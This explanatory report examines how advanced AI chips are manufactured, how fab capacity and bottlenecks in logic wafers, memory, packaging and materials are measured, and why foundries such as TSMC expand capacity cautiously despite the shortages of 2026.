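# Government Planning of Advanced Chip Manufacturing Capacity

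## How advanced chips are made and how capacity is counted

Advanced semiconductor chips run AI data centres, high-end phones and many modern weapons, and a handful of firms make nearly all of them. The factories (fabs) cost tens of billions of dollars and take years to build. The United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China all now use public money to influence how many fabs firms build and where. Government-led planning here means that a public body estimates how much manufacturing capacity it will need and then acts to secure it. Judging such a plan requires knowing what a fab produces, how the industry counts that output and what it costs.

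### From design to finished accelerator

An AI accelerator is a package of chips for training or running AI models. The latest from NVIDIA, the American firm that leads this market, is called Rubin. Getting Rubin from design to data centre involves most of the chip industry.

NVIDIA designs the chip but owns no fabs. Its engineers use specialised design software to produce a set of patterns for the chip's layers. The American firms Synopsys and Cadence lead the market for this software. AMD, Google and Amazon also design accelerators and leave the manufacturing to other companies.

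That work falls to a foundry, a firm that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC of Taiwan makes Rubin using a version of its 3-nanometre process, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. (The nanometre figure is the name of a generation of technology and no longer a measurement of anything on the chip.) Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States compete with TSMC to make the most advanced chips. The foundry starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across, often from a Japanese supplier such as Shin-Etsu or SUMCO. It lays a thin film on the wafer, coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it through a mask, and etches away the parts that the pattern leaves exposed. It repeats these steps for dozens of layers.

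The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells machines that print with it. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the other equipment. American, European and Japanese toolmakers together earned 91% of the world's chipmaking equipment revenue in 2022, according to *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), a study by Boston Consulting Group and the American industry's trade association.

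A printing machine can expose only a limited area at a time, and this "reticle limit" caps the size of a single chip, or die. NVIDIA works around the limit by joining two dies of the maximum size, which together hold 336 billion transistors. According to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026), each die measures around 800 square millimetres, the area of a square about 28 mm on a side.

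High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from different companies, mainly SK hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron. Rubin carries up to 288 GB of it, in stacks of twelve memory dies. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time* (2025) reports eight sites for these stacks on each accelerator, which makes 96 memory dies when all are filled. Each stack sits on a base die that handles the connections. TSMC makes some of these base dies on the same 3 nm lines that serve phones, cars and AI processors, according to its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), so memory also uses a little foundry capacity.

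Advanced packaging then joins the parts. TSMC's version, CoWoS, places logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of very fine wiring, which carries data far faster than an ordinary circuit board. Intel has a rival method called EMIB, and ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States package and test chips for many customers. Chips are tested before and after packaging, on machines from firms such as Advantest and Teradyne. The early test saves a good deal of money, since an undetected faulty logic die can ruin a package with eight stacks of working memory in it. Unfinished chips often cross national borders between steps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

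### Wafers, yield and finished chips

The industry usually measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of blank wafers it can put into production. Chips vary too much in size to be a good unit. American Affairs' *Solving America’s Chip Manufacturing Crisis* (2025) estimates that a fab with 100,000 wafer starts a month could make about 262 million PC processors a year, or about 218 per wafer. A wafer has room for only about 60 dies the size of Rubin's, and each Rubin accelerator needs two.

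The number of fabs is also a poor measure of capacity. TSMC calls a plant with about 10,000 wafer starts a month a "mini-fab", one with about 25,000 a "mega-fab" and one with more than 100,000 a "giga-fab". It also builds in phases, and Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* lists several phases under a single fab number. An announcement of "three new fabs" can therefore refer to very different amounts of capacity.

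This calculation uses invented figures to show how wafer capacity translates into finished products. A foundry has a fab rated at 10,000 wafers a month and uses it only to make two-die accelerators.

| Step | Assumption | Monthly result |
|---|---|---|
| Rated capacity | | 10,000 wafers |
| Wafers started | 90% utilisation | 9,000 wafers |
| Dies on those wafers | 60 per wafer | 540,000 dies |
| Dies that work | 70% yield | 378,000 dies |
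| Pairs ready for packaging | 2 dies each | 189,000 pairs |
| Accelerators that pass the final test | 95% packaging yield | about 180,000 |

Multiplying the rated capacity by 60 and halving the result gives 300,000 pairs of dies a month, but the fab produces 189,000. Most of the gap comes from yield, the share of dies that work. If the foundry's engineers raise yield from 70% to 80%, the fab delivers about 26,000 more accelerators a month with the same machines and wafers. In practice, designers reduce the loss by switching off the faulty parts of a die and selling the rest. At eight stacks each, the 189,000 pairs also need about 1.5 million stacks of memory a month, which this fab does not make.

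Utilisation, the share of capacity in use, can fall because orders are short, but also because machines break down. Fabs run around the clock, so when an EUV machine stops for repair, wafers queue behind it unless the plant has a spare. American Affairs points out that spares take up a smaller share of the budget at a very large fab than at a small one with only a few such machines. Large fabs also improve their yield faster, because yield rises with the number of wafers that engineers have already processed. Intel and TSMC have long tuned a process at one site and then copied it to the others, down to the equipment settings. Until a new fab's yield catches up, its useful output is well below its rated capacity.

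Manufacturers can also move capacity between processes. TSMC is converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm work and shifts support among its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines as demand changes. Part of any increase in 3 nm capacity therefore comes from 5 nm, so a planner who adds up the announced increases for each process will overestimate total growth.

Outsiders also struggle to count capacity because firms seldom publish these numbers. *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one*, which is only a blog post from Borecraft, puts TSMC's 2 nm capacity at the end of 2026 near 90,000 wafer starts a month and mentions estimates as high as 140,000. The higher figure is more than 50% above the lower, even though this is the best-known process of the best-known foundry.

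### What a fab costs and how long it takes

According to American Affairs, a large leading-edge fab costs $20–30 billion. TSMC's plans for Arizona fit that range. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its managers described an additional $100 billion investment there for "probably" four or more plants, including packaging plants, which averages $25 billion or somewhat less per plant. TSMC has allocated 70–80% of its total 2026 capital budget of $60–64 billion to advanced processes, about 10% to specialty processes, and the remaining 10–20% to advanced packaging, testing, mask making and other items.

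The building comes first, followed by the tools, which cost more. In 2026, Intel's spending on tools is rising as its construction spending falls, according to Moor Insights & Strategy's *Intel’s Leading-Edge Buildout Showcases What It Takes to Create a Modern Chip* (2026).

C.C. Wei, the chairman of TSMC, says a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. TSMC's second Arizona fab has taken longer than the low end of that range. According to the Congressional Research Service, TSMC announced the fab in December 2022 and planned to start production in 2026. Construction was complete by April 2026, but TSMC did not expect volume production until the second half of 2027. In the intervening year or more, engineers install tools, run trial wafers and work on the yield. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* describes a similar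 sequence for the third Arizona fab, with equipment in place in late 2027, trial production in 2028 and volume production in 2029 if all goes well. Micron has also delayed a memory plant, moving the opening of its first fab in Clay, New York, from 2028 to the third quarter of 2030.

By Wei's figures, a firm that decides in late 2026 to build a new fab would reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031. This assumes that the manufacturing process already exists. A new process takes longer, and TSMC now allows five to seven years to develop its next generation, A14, build the capacity and reach volume production. Converting older tools and getting more wafers from existing lines are both faster than building a fab, but they can add only a limited amount of capacity.

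Once the fab is built, most of its cost is fixed. If the owner writes off $25 billion evenly over five years, the charge is $5 billion a year regardless of output, so the charge per wafer is twice as high at half capacity as at full capacity. Spending on chemicals and some of the electricity varies with the number of wafers, but the clean rooms always need filtered air, and staff who understand the process are hard to lay off and rehire. The owner can't easily put the plant to another use, although tools can often be moved to a similar manufacturing process, as in TSMC's conversions.

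TSMC's accounts show this effect. Its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) rose to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, which TSMC attributed partly to higher utilisation. It expected starting 2 nm production to lower the margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of the year. Its 3 nm process went into production in late 2022 and was due to reach the company's average margin only in the second half of 2026. Once the firm has written off the equipment, margins are "generally very high", according to its finance chief. The profitable years therefore come late, and if demand is weak in the second or third year, the owner has paid for the fab but not yet reached them.

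### What counts as government-led planning

The definition at the start of this section has two parts, a view of the capacity needed and action to obtain it. Governments have published goals that partly express such a view. Varadarajan and colleagues list a European goal of a 20% share of the world market by 2030, a Chinese goal of 70% self-sufficiency by 2025, and a Japanese goal of $112 billion in sales by 2030. None of these goals specifies a number of wafers, and someone still has to work out which plants would meet them.

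A subsidy without a capacity goal falls outside the definition. For example, a tax credit for a fixed share of the cost of any qualifying fab lets firms decide how much to build and of what kind, and the government learns the total afterwards. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 set up a credit of this kind, but it also set up grants, which are much closer to planning because officials chose among projects with gaps in the domestic supply chain in mind.

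Export controls restrict who may buy chips or the tools for making them. They may change where firms want to build, but they don't set or fund any amount of capacity. Rationing determines who gets existing output first. TSMC already does this when it allocates scarce wafers among its customers' processors and accelerators. A government could order it to serve hospitals or the army first, but that would not increase the number of wafers started.

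Planners usually want more total output, output in safer places, or both. TSMC is building 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years. These will add a great deal of output but leave the world about as exposed as before to an earthquake or a blockade there. If a subsidy instead draws to Arizona a fab that TSMC would otherwise have built in Taiwan, of the same size and on the same schedule, production moves to a safer place but total output does not rise. It may even fall, because a given budget buys less in a more expensive place. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points in the early years and by 3 to 4 later.

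Official documents often use the word "resilience", which tends to blur the two aims. Varadarajan and colleagues define it broadly as better geographic diversification of the supply chain. By that definition, producing fewer wafers but spreading production more evenly around the world would count as an improvement. Their forecast also shows that a country's output can grow much faster than its share. They expect American fab capacity to grow by 203% between 2022 and 2032, the fastest rate anywhere, but the American share of world capacity to rise only from 10% to 14%, because other countries are building too.

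A fab's location only partly determines how exposed its chips are to disruption abroad. A die made in Arizona that must be flown to Taiwan for packaging is still exposed to events in Taiwan, which is a reason to examine the packaging plants in TSMC's Arizona plan as closely as the fabs.

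## What makes one part of the supply chain a bottleneck

An accelerator can't be sold until it has all of its logic dies and memory and has been packaged, so whichever of these is in shortest supply limits how many the industry can ship. That step is the bottleneck, where extra capacity would raise final output, while extra capacity elsewhere would only add to the stock of unused parts. A government that wants more accelerators has to find out which step is the bottleneck now, and then guess which one will be in three or four years, when a new plant opens.

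### A worked example

Suppose every accelerator needs two logic chips, eight memory stacks and one packaging slot, and suppliers can deliver the invented monthly amounts below.

| Step | Monthly supply | Needed per accelerator | Accelerators this allows | The same with 20% more memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic chips | 600,000 | 2 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Memory stacks | 2,000,000 | 8 | 250,000 | 300,000 |
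| Packaging slots | 280,000 | 1 | 280,000 | 280,000 |
| **Output (the smallest of the three)** | | | **250,000** | **280,000** |

Memory is the bottleneck at the start, so building 50,000 more packaging slots would not increase accelerator output. If the memory makers raise their supply by 20%, they deliver enough for 300,000 accelerators, but output rises only 12%, to 280,000, because packaging becomes the bottleneck. The surplus 160,000 memory stacks a month go into storage.

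If packaging firms then expanded to 350,000 slots, output would rise again, but only to 300,000, because both logic and memory run out at that level. Adding only logic or only memory would not raise output further, so a planner who tests the steps one at a time would conclude that there is no bottleneck. Expanding one step shifts the limit to another, so a single project tends to raise output by less than the capacity it adds.

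Real supply chains are somewhat more flexible than this. A designer short of memory could sell a version with fewer stacks, and manufacturers can shift some capacity from one product to another, but neither can do much of this within a month.

### Chokepoints, high prices and long waits

A chokepoint is a step that so few firms or countries control that they could cut everyone else off. It may or may not be limiting output. The Japanese company Ajinomoto makes an insulating film used in substrates, the small, dense circuit boards underneath nearly all advanced processors. *The state of ABF substrates in data center silicon in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts Ajinomoto's share of the market at 95% or more. The industry has depended on this film since the late 1990s, through both shortages and gluts. A fire at Ajinomoto's plants would severely disrupt processor production at any time, but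 a second film supplier would not increase accelerator output in a month when a memory shortage is limiting it.

A component's share of spending is also a poor guide to whether it is the bottleneck. The research institute Epoch AI estimates what NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon spend on the parts of their AI chips. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Yet by its estimates, packaging made up only 19% of component spending at the start of 2024 and 15% at the end of 2025, while memory rose from 52% to 63%, so a planner who ranked components by spending would have put memory first.

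A sudden price rise is better evidence of a bottleneck than a high price, although some suppliers ration their output instead of charging as much as buyers would pay. In June 2026, C.C. Wei of TSMC said he envied the memory makers' 80% gross margins but would never copy their price increases (Cabili, 2026, *TSMC chief says AI chip demand will outpace supply for years*). TSMC's wafers can therefore be scarcer than their price suggests.

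Long delivery times don't reduce output for buyers who order early enough. In October 2026, some orders for printed circuit boards would take up to 30 months to fill, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI demand triggers massive PCB shortage for PC makers* (2026), which relays interviews by Nikkei Asia. A server maker that ordered early enough can still ship on schedule, but the PC makers in those interviews were struggling to get enough boards for the coming year's models, so the shortage limited their output.

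### How the limit moved between 2023 and 2026

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (May 2026) that packaging limited the production of AI chips in 2023. Electricity for data centres was the most common limit on AI companies in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 the chips themselves became the tightest limit, with logic wafers and memory the scarcest parts.

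The packaging shortage eased because TSMC added a lot of capacity. Epoch AI uses estimates that put CoWoS packaging capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. CNAS cites a 2025 study by another think tank and remarks by company executives on the power shortage that followed, but it gives no comparable figure.

Epoch AI names different bottlenecks from CNAS for the same two years, with packaging first and memory from 2025. Much of the disagreement arises because Epoch AI counts finished chips, whereas CNAS looks at computing power in use, which also requires a building and a grid connection. Packaging can be the bottleneck for chips while power is the bottleneck for working data centres. For any one company, though, only one of these can limit its computing power. If a company already had chips in a warehouse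 waiting for electricity, more packaging capacity would not increase its computing power.

Epoch AI estimated how many chips the four designers made in 2025 and what share of the world's supply of wafers, memory and packaging those chips used, adjusting for the roughly 16 weeks between when a foundry makes a logic die and when the chip ships. The four designers took over 90% of the packaging and the HBM but only about 12% of the advanced logic. They can therefore get more advanced logic by outbidding phone makers, but have to wait for new capacity to get much more packaging or HBM.

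This inference is stronger for packaging than for memory. For packaging, Epoch AI divides by estimated capacity. For HBM, it divides by Micron's estimate of the market's size in dollars, so the 90% figure is a share of sales and doesn't show whether HBM makers had any to spare. The share also rose partly because American export controls shut out Chinese buyers, which by itself would have left more HBM for everyone else. Better evidence of a shortage is that all three HBM makers had effectively sold out and that customers reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines.

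Logic capacity became scarce once AI chip designers moved to the 3 nm process. According to CNAS, TSMC's 3 nm lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and have run near or above 100% since late 2025. (They can exceed 100% because rated capacity includes time for maintenance, and TSMC has been postponing some of it.) Nvidia's Rubin and Google's latest accelerator both use 3 nm, as do many phones. AI chip designers can outbid other buyers for this capacity, but production of AI computing power is more than tripling each year, so less and less remains for them to take from others. Customers have booked TSMC's 2 nm capacity through 2028 and all the capacity of a fourth Arizona fab on which construction had not begun.

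The most quoted figure for this shortage is Wei's statement in November 2025 that TSMC's advanced capacity was about three times short. The figure is vague. As Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says advanced‑node capacity falls 'about three times short' of AI demand* (2025) points out, he did not specify which processes he meant, and he was comparing capacity with what customers planned to use, which commits them to less than an order does. His forecasts have also shifted. CNAS quotes him in April 2026 as expecting supply to meet demand in 2027, but in June he told shareholders that it would take "a long time".

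The memory shortage has spread well beyond AI. HBM is built from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones, but a gigabyte of HBM takes as many wafers as three to four gigabytes of standard DRAM. Manufacturers that convert lines to HBM therefore make much less ordinary memory. They also cut their investment in new fabs in 2023 and 2024. CNAS reports that some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025, and that analysts expected higher memory prices to shrink the PC and smartphone markets by 11% and 13% respectively in 2026. Meta has decided to keep some old servers running for longer because it can't buy new ones fast enough.

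Forecasts differ on when the memory shortage will end. Epoch AI expects it to last through 2027. CNAS quotes a forecast of 2030 from the head of SK hynix, although its footnote attributes the forecast to the chairman of the parent group. Both men run businesses that earn more when customers expect a long shortage.

Meanwhile, packaging has tightened again. In the spring, CNAS cited a description of CoWoS as "tight but easing". *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that by September it was in short supply, along with TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm wafers. The following month, there were reports that TSMC might raise its packaging prices by up to 20%. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* adds that packaging tools now take up to eight months to arrive, up from three to six, and that Rubin may need up to seven times as long on the test machines as NVIDIA's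 chips of two generations earlier. If so, test capacity that was sufficient for the older chips will be too small for the same number of Rubin chips.

The capacity estimates in these October reports do not match. Tom's Hardware cites just over 106,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs* (2026) relays figures of more than 130,000 in 2026 and 200,000 in 2027. Packaging capacity would more than double in a year under the first estimates but grow by about half under the second. Because growth in wafer and memory supply is also uncertain, this difference is large enough to determine whether packaging is the bottleneck in 2027.

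### Machines and materials in late 2026

Adding machines relieves a shortage only after a delay. One more EUV machine could increase wafer output once a fab has installed it and tuned the process, but it would not increase the number of accelerators made this month.

In July, ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and was considering another 30% in 2028, which would bring the total to about 85 and then 110. In October it acknowledged that this would not meet demand in either year. It is now trying to add perhaps a dozen more machines in 2028, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). The first phase of its new campus in the Netherlands will not be ready until 2029. ASML says that its own suppliers, including the optics maker Zeiss, are not limiting its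 output. It requires down payments large enough to hurt a customer that cancels, so its order book is firmer evidence than the plans behind Wei's figure.

TSMC, by contrast, said in July that it did not expect equipment supply to constrain its expansion. The two statements could both be true if TSMC, as ASML's largest customer, has already secured its machines and the shortfall affects Samsung, SK hynix, Micron or a newcomer instead. But one of TSMC's senior managers said that by July its expected equipment needs had reached 1.9 times the original estimate. Jacob (2026) reports in *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* that ASML's advanced machines take more than a year to arrive after being ordered. A chipmaker that underestimated its needs in 2026 can therefore do little before 2028 except upgrade the machines it has. ASML's revenue from service and upgrades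 rose by 19% in the third quarter.

Intel disclosed in its third-quarter filing with the American securities regulator that a shortage of substrates had kept it from fully meeting demand for data-centre processors. This is unusually direct evidence of a bottleneck, since more substrates would have meant more processors sold. However, it concerns Intel's central processors and does not prove that accelerators were held up in the same way. Intel has since signed two supply agreements worth $5.3–6.1 billion. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Substrate shortages emerge as AI chip market's new bottleneck*, Samsung Electro-Mechanics will spend about $5 billion on new lines in South Korea and Vietnam, with funding and purchase commitments from customers. The first line starts mass production in September 2028 and the second in June 2030, and the company already says that they will not satisfy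 all of its customers.

Some packages also need a glass cloth that hardly expands when heated, which the Japanese firm Nittobo sells as T-glass. In June, *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027* (Wang, 2026) reported that the two largest suppliers, Nittobo and Taiwan Glass, were short of capacity. By November, supply was still short, even though Nittobo planned to reach 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 capacity by fiscal 2029 (Li, 2026, *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*). The latest addition to that plan costs ¥20 billion, or about $127 million. TSMC pays around two hundred times as much for one plant in Arizona, yet a shortage of cloth could delay the packaging of that plant's chips. Planners who rank projects by size will tend to overlook such inputs.

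Circuit boards depend on similar materials. One Taiwanese PC maker told Nikkei that the cost of copper-clad laminate, the base sheet of a circuit board, had risen at least twelvefold since July. A leading laminate supplier is taking orders into 2030 even though it plans to triple its capacity by 2028.

Fabs also cannot run without gases such as neon and helium. None of the industry statements that CNAS collected between October 2025 and April 2026 names gases as a limit. That is weak evidence that supply was adequate, and it does not cover the rest of 2026. Gases may be a chokepoint that has not yet become a bottleneck.

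### Why companies run into different limits

In late 2025, Microsoft's main worry was energy. A few months later, OpenAI's executives said that chips had replaced power as their limit, and in March one of them specified memory. Google was short of packaging, which reportedly led industry analysts to cut their forecasts of its 2026 production from four million accelerators to three million. Broadcom, which designs chips for Google, was short of wafers in December 2026 and also named optical components and circuit boards, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026).

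These companies buy from the same few suppliers, but each has different contracts. In the invented example, one designer might hold contracts for 100,000 logic chips, 480,000 memory stacks and 40,000 packaging slots a month. It has enough logic chips for 50,000 accelerators and enough memory for 60,000, but it can package only 40,000. If officials ask, it will tell them that packaging is the bottleneck, although memory is the bottleneck for the industry as a whole. It also has 160,000 stacks a month that it can't use. If it keeps them, the other designers make 20,000 fewer accelerators, and total output falls from 250,000 to 230,000. Long contracts therefore affect how many accelerators the industry makes, as well as who gets them.

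TSMC's choice of customers also matters. Chen's sources say that NVIDIA and Apple still take most of TSMC's advanced wafers and packaging, while Amazon has recently obtained more 3 nm capacity. According to CNAS, TSMC reserves capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even when others would pay more.

An expected power shortage can cause a chip shortage later. Suppose a cloud company in 2024 expects to have electricity for only half the accelerators it could afford. It orders half, so the foundry builds less capacity. By 2027 the utility has finished the power line and the company wants the other half, but nobody has built the capacity to make them. CNAS describes the first part of this process, in which companies that expect to lack power buy fewer chips and so give manufacturers less reason to expand.

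In October 2026 TSMC was sending staff to the United States to check for themselves how data-centre construction was going and whether the sites would have electricity, according to ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США*, a Russian account of a story in The Register. Reports in June had suggested that builders had started on only half of the American data centres meant to open that year. TSMC also allows for shortages of memory and packaging when it decides how many wafers to add. In January, according to Wei, his customers had told him to ignore everything except the silicon shortage.

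## Why chipmakers build less than their customers ask for

In January 2026, TSMC's customers wanted its chief executive, C.C. Wei, to think only about the shortage of silicon, but he also had to consider what would happen to the company if it built the plants and customers then bought less than they had forecast. TSMC raised its spending sharply that year but still had no wafers to spare. An example with invented numbers helps explain why a sensible firm might leave some customers short.

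### A $20 billion decision

Suppose a foundry can build a plant for $20 billion. Once the plant runs, it earns an operating profit, which is revenue minus running costs, not counting construction. Over the plant's lifetime, these profits have a present value of $32 billion if demand turns out high and $6 billion if it turns out low. Present value counts later profits for less, because money in ten years is worth less than money now.

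| | High demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime operating profit | $32 billion | $6 billion |
| Construction cost | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| **Gain or loss** | **+$12 billion** | **−$14 billion** |

If demand were low, the foundry would still run the plant to recover $6 billion, but it would lose the other $14 billion.

If *p* is the chance of high demand, the expected operating profit in billions of dollars is 32*p* + 6(1 − *p*), or 6 + 26*p*. The plant costs $20 billion, so it breaks even when *p* is 14/26, or about 54%. A foundry that puts the chance at 40% expects an operating profit of $16.4 billion, which is $3.6 billion less than the plant costs, so it declines to build.

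Demand may still turn out to be high. Customers will then be short of chips and will say, rightly in hindsight, that the foundry should have built more. But the foundry's decision was reasonable given what it knew, so a shortage alone doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake.

Whether the foundry should build depends as much on what it would earn if demand is low as on the odds of high demand. If it could earn $10 billion instead of $6 billion when demand is low by moving some of the tools to other work, it would break even at a 45% chance of high demand. TSMC's practice of converting tools from one process to another therefore makes building a little less risky.

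### Why a firm may wait even when building would pay

If the foundry puts the chance of high demand at 60%, it expects $21.6 billion from the plant, a gain of $1.6 billion, so building looks worthwhile.

But the foundry may do better to wait a year if it will know by then whether demand is high. It would then have a 60% chance of building and gaining $12 billion, and a 40% chance of not building and losing nothing. The average gain is $7.2 billion, or about $6.5 billion today if the foundry discounts a year's delay at 10%. Waiting is therefore worth $4.9 billion more than building now.

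Economists call this the option value of waiting. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). It applies when a firm can't get its money back, is uncertain about the future and can delay the decision. The first two conditions fit an investment in a leading-edge fab very well.

In this example, a foundry that has to decide now or never builds if the chance of high demand is above 54%. If it can wait a year to find out what demand will be, it builds now only if that chance is above about 93%. Between the two figures, the plant would make money on average, but the foundry still waits. Even for the foundry that declined to build at 40%, the right to decide next year is worth $4.4 billion. If demand turns out to be high, waiting means that customers get the plant they need a year later.

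These figures overstate the case for waiting because they assume that a year settles whether demand will be high and that waiting only delays the profits. If a year taught it nothing, the foundry should build now, since waiting would only postpone the $1.6 billion. More importantly, a rival might use the year to sign up the foundry's customers. At a 60% chance of high demand, building now is the better choice if waiting would cost the foundry more than about 28% of its high-demand profits. A firm with close rivals therefore has more reason to build early than one whose customers have nowhere else to go.

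TSMC's customers can leave only slowly. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that a designer needs two to three years to make full use of a new process and another one to two to bring the product to full volume. In July he contrasted choosing a foundry with buying milk at 7-Eleven, where an unhappy shopper can go to the next shop. TSMC therefore loses few customers during a year's delay. But a customer that has spent three years designing for Intel's process will not come back quickly, so TSMC has reason to worry before anyone leaves.

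A firm can also do part of the work early and leave the larger decision open. TSMC's plans for Arizona have grown from $12 billion in 2020 to more than $265 billion, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*, and TSMC has decided on the money in stages. When analysts asked twice in July for a timetable for the latest $100 billion, Wei said the schedule would depend on the market. By January, TSMC had bought a second large plot nearby, partly for flexibility. Land costs little compared with the tools that go into a fab, so a planner who counts the whole $265 billion as future capacity is including much that TSMC can still postpone.

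### Orders that disappear

The last shortage showed that a foundry can badly misjudge demand when it relies on the obvious source, its customers, for its estimate.

Early in the pandemic, carmakers and electronics firms expected a slump and cancelled their chip orders. When demand recovered, chipmakers had already given the capacity to other customers. Cars worth tens of thousands of dollars sat unfinished because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars, and CNAS cites an estimate that the shortage cost the car industry $210 billion in 2021. Chipmakers expanded in response, but many of the orders turned out to be duplicates that buyers had placed to make sure they got enough. The chipmakers ended up with idle plants and heavy losses.

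Double ordering inflates apparent demand during a shortage. A company that needs 100,000 chips and fears that no supplier will deliver in full might order 100,000 from each of two suppliers, planning to cancel whichever order it doesn't need. The industry then sees demand for 200,000. As new capacity opens and deliveries improve, the company cancels, and half of the apparent demand disappears just as the plants built to serve it come into use. The worse the shortage, the more reason buyers have to double order, and the less reliable order books become as a measure of real demand.

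Wei seems to see a similar problem with AI demand, although he doesn't accuse anyone of ordering twice. He said in July that he believed what each customer told him about its needs, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because chief executives are paid to be aggressive. If three cloud companies each plan in good faith to win half of the same market, their forecasts add up to 150% of it, and the foundry has no way to know which forecasts are too high.

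The memory industry has suffered most from this. High prices lead memory makers to build new plants, which take years to open, and by then the industry has often built too much. Standard memory from one maker does much the same job as another's, so in a glut buyers take the cheapest. Each maker has already spent the construction money, so it keeps its plant running as long as the price covers its running costs, and low prices can last a long time. CNAS reports that such busts have bankrupted one company after another and reduced the number of main producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three today.

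These three memory makers were losing money on memory in 2023 and 2024, and they cut their investment in new fabs. The cuts were badly timed, given AI companies' demand two years later, but the losses also left the firms with less to spend. By July 2026, Wei envied the memory makers' gross margin of 86%. An industry that goes from losses to such margins in about two years could presumably return to losses, and its managers have all seen that happen.

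### What TSMC has spent, and what Wei was afraid of

TSMC has never had a bust as large as the memory makers', but it also spent cautiously for several years. In January, the company gave exact spending figures for 2024 and 2025 and totals for the last three and five years. The earlier figures below come from subtracting from these totals.

| Year | Capital spending |
|---|---|
| 2021 and 2022 together | about $66 billion |
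| 2023 | about $30 billion |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion |
| 2026 (plan in January) | $52–56 billion |
| 2026 (plan since July) | $60–64 billion |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and spending on AI data centres rose sharply soon afterwards, but TSMC's capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024.

Wei was still worried when TSMC did decide to spend more. In January, an analyst asked him whether the world was in an AI bubble. He replied that he was "very nervous about it" too, and that it would be "a big disaster" if TSMC invested $52–56 billion without care. He had spent three or four months talking to his customers and to the cloud companies that buy from them. The cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he checked their finances and found them "very rich". Their finances show that they can pay for chips in 2028, but not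 that they will want them.

Wei said that the 2026 budget would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. He was building for 2028 and 2029. By July he expected very strong demand until 2029 or 2030, though he was not sure whether it would dip before then. A dip could still hurt a chipmaker, because a fab is most profitable after its tools are fully depreciated.

TSMC has grown more confident since January. It moved its capital spending plan for 2026 to about $56 billion in April and to $60–64 billion in July, and kept that figure in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). It also plans to spend far more from 2026 to 2028 than the $101 billion it spent in the previous three years. In October it added another 3 nm fab in Taiwan to its plans, with production due in the first half of 2028. But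 Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026) quotes Wei as saying that TSMC was being prudent in planning for 2027 because expensive components were hurting sales of consumer products.

The dollar figures make the expansion look bigger than it is. Wei attributed the July increase mainly to rising demand but also to more expensive tools, and spending that only covers higher prices adds no capacity. TSMC also says that 2 nm capacity costs substantially more to build than the same amount of 3 nm capacity.

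TSMC's capital spending has also grown little faster than its sales. It was about a third of revenue in both 2024 and 2025. If revenue grows by 44% in 2026, as TSMC now forecasts, its capital budget for the year will be 34–36% of revenue. Much of that budget is still unspent. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* puts capital spending for the first nine months at $40.64 billion, including $13.84 billion in the third quarter. TSMC would have to spend more than $19 billion in the fourth quarter to reach even the bottom of its budget range.

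### Thompson's argument that customers carry the risk

The analyst Ben Thompson thinks this caution has been very expensive for everyone else. In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, written shortly after the January call, he traces the shortage to TSMC's flat spending after 2021 and calls the company a brake on the growth of AI. The big cloud companies all say they could sell more computing power if they had it. By his reasoning, they have already lost a lot of revenue because TSMC was slower than they were to believe in AI.

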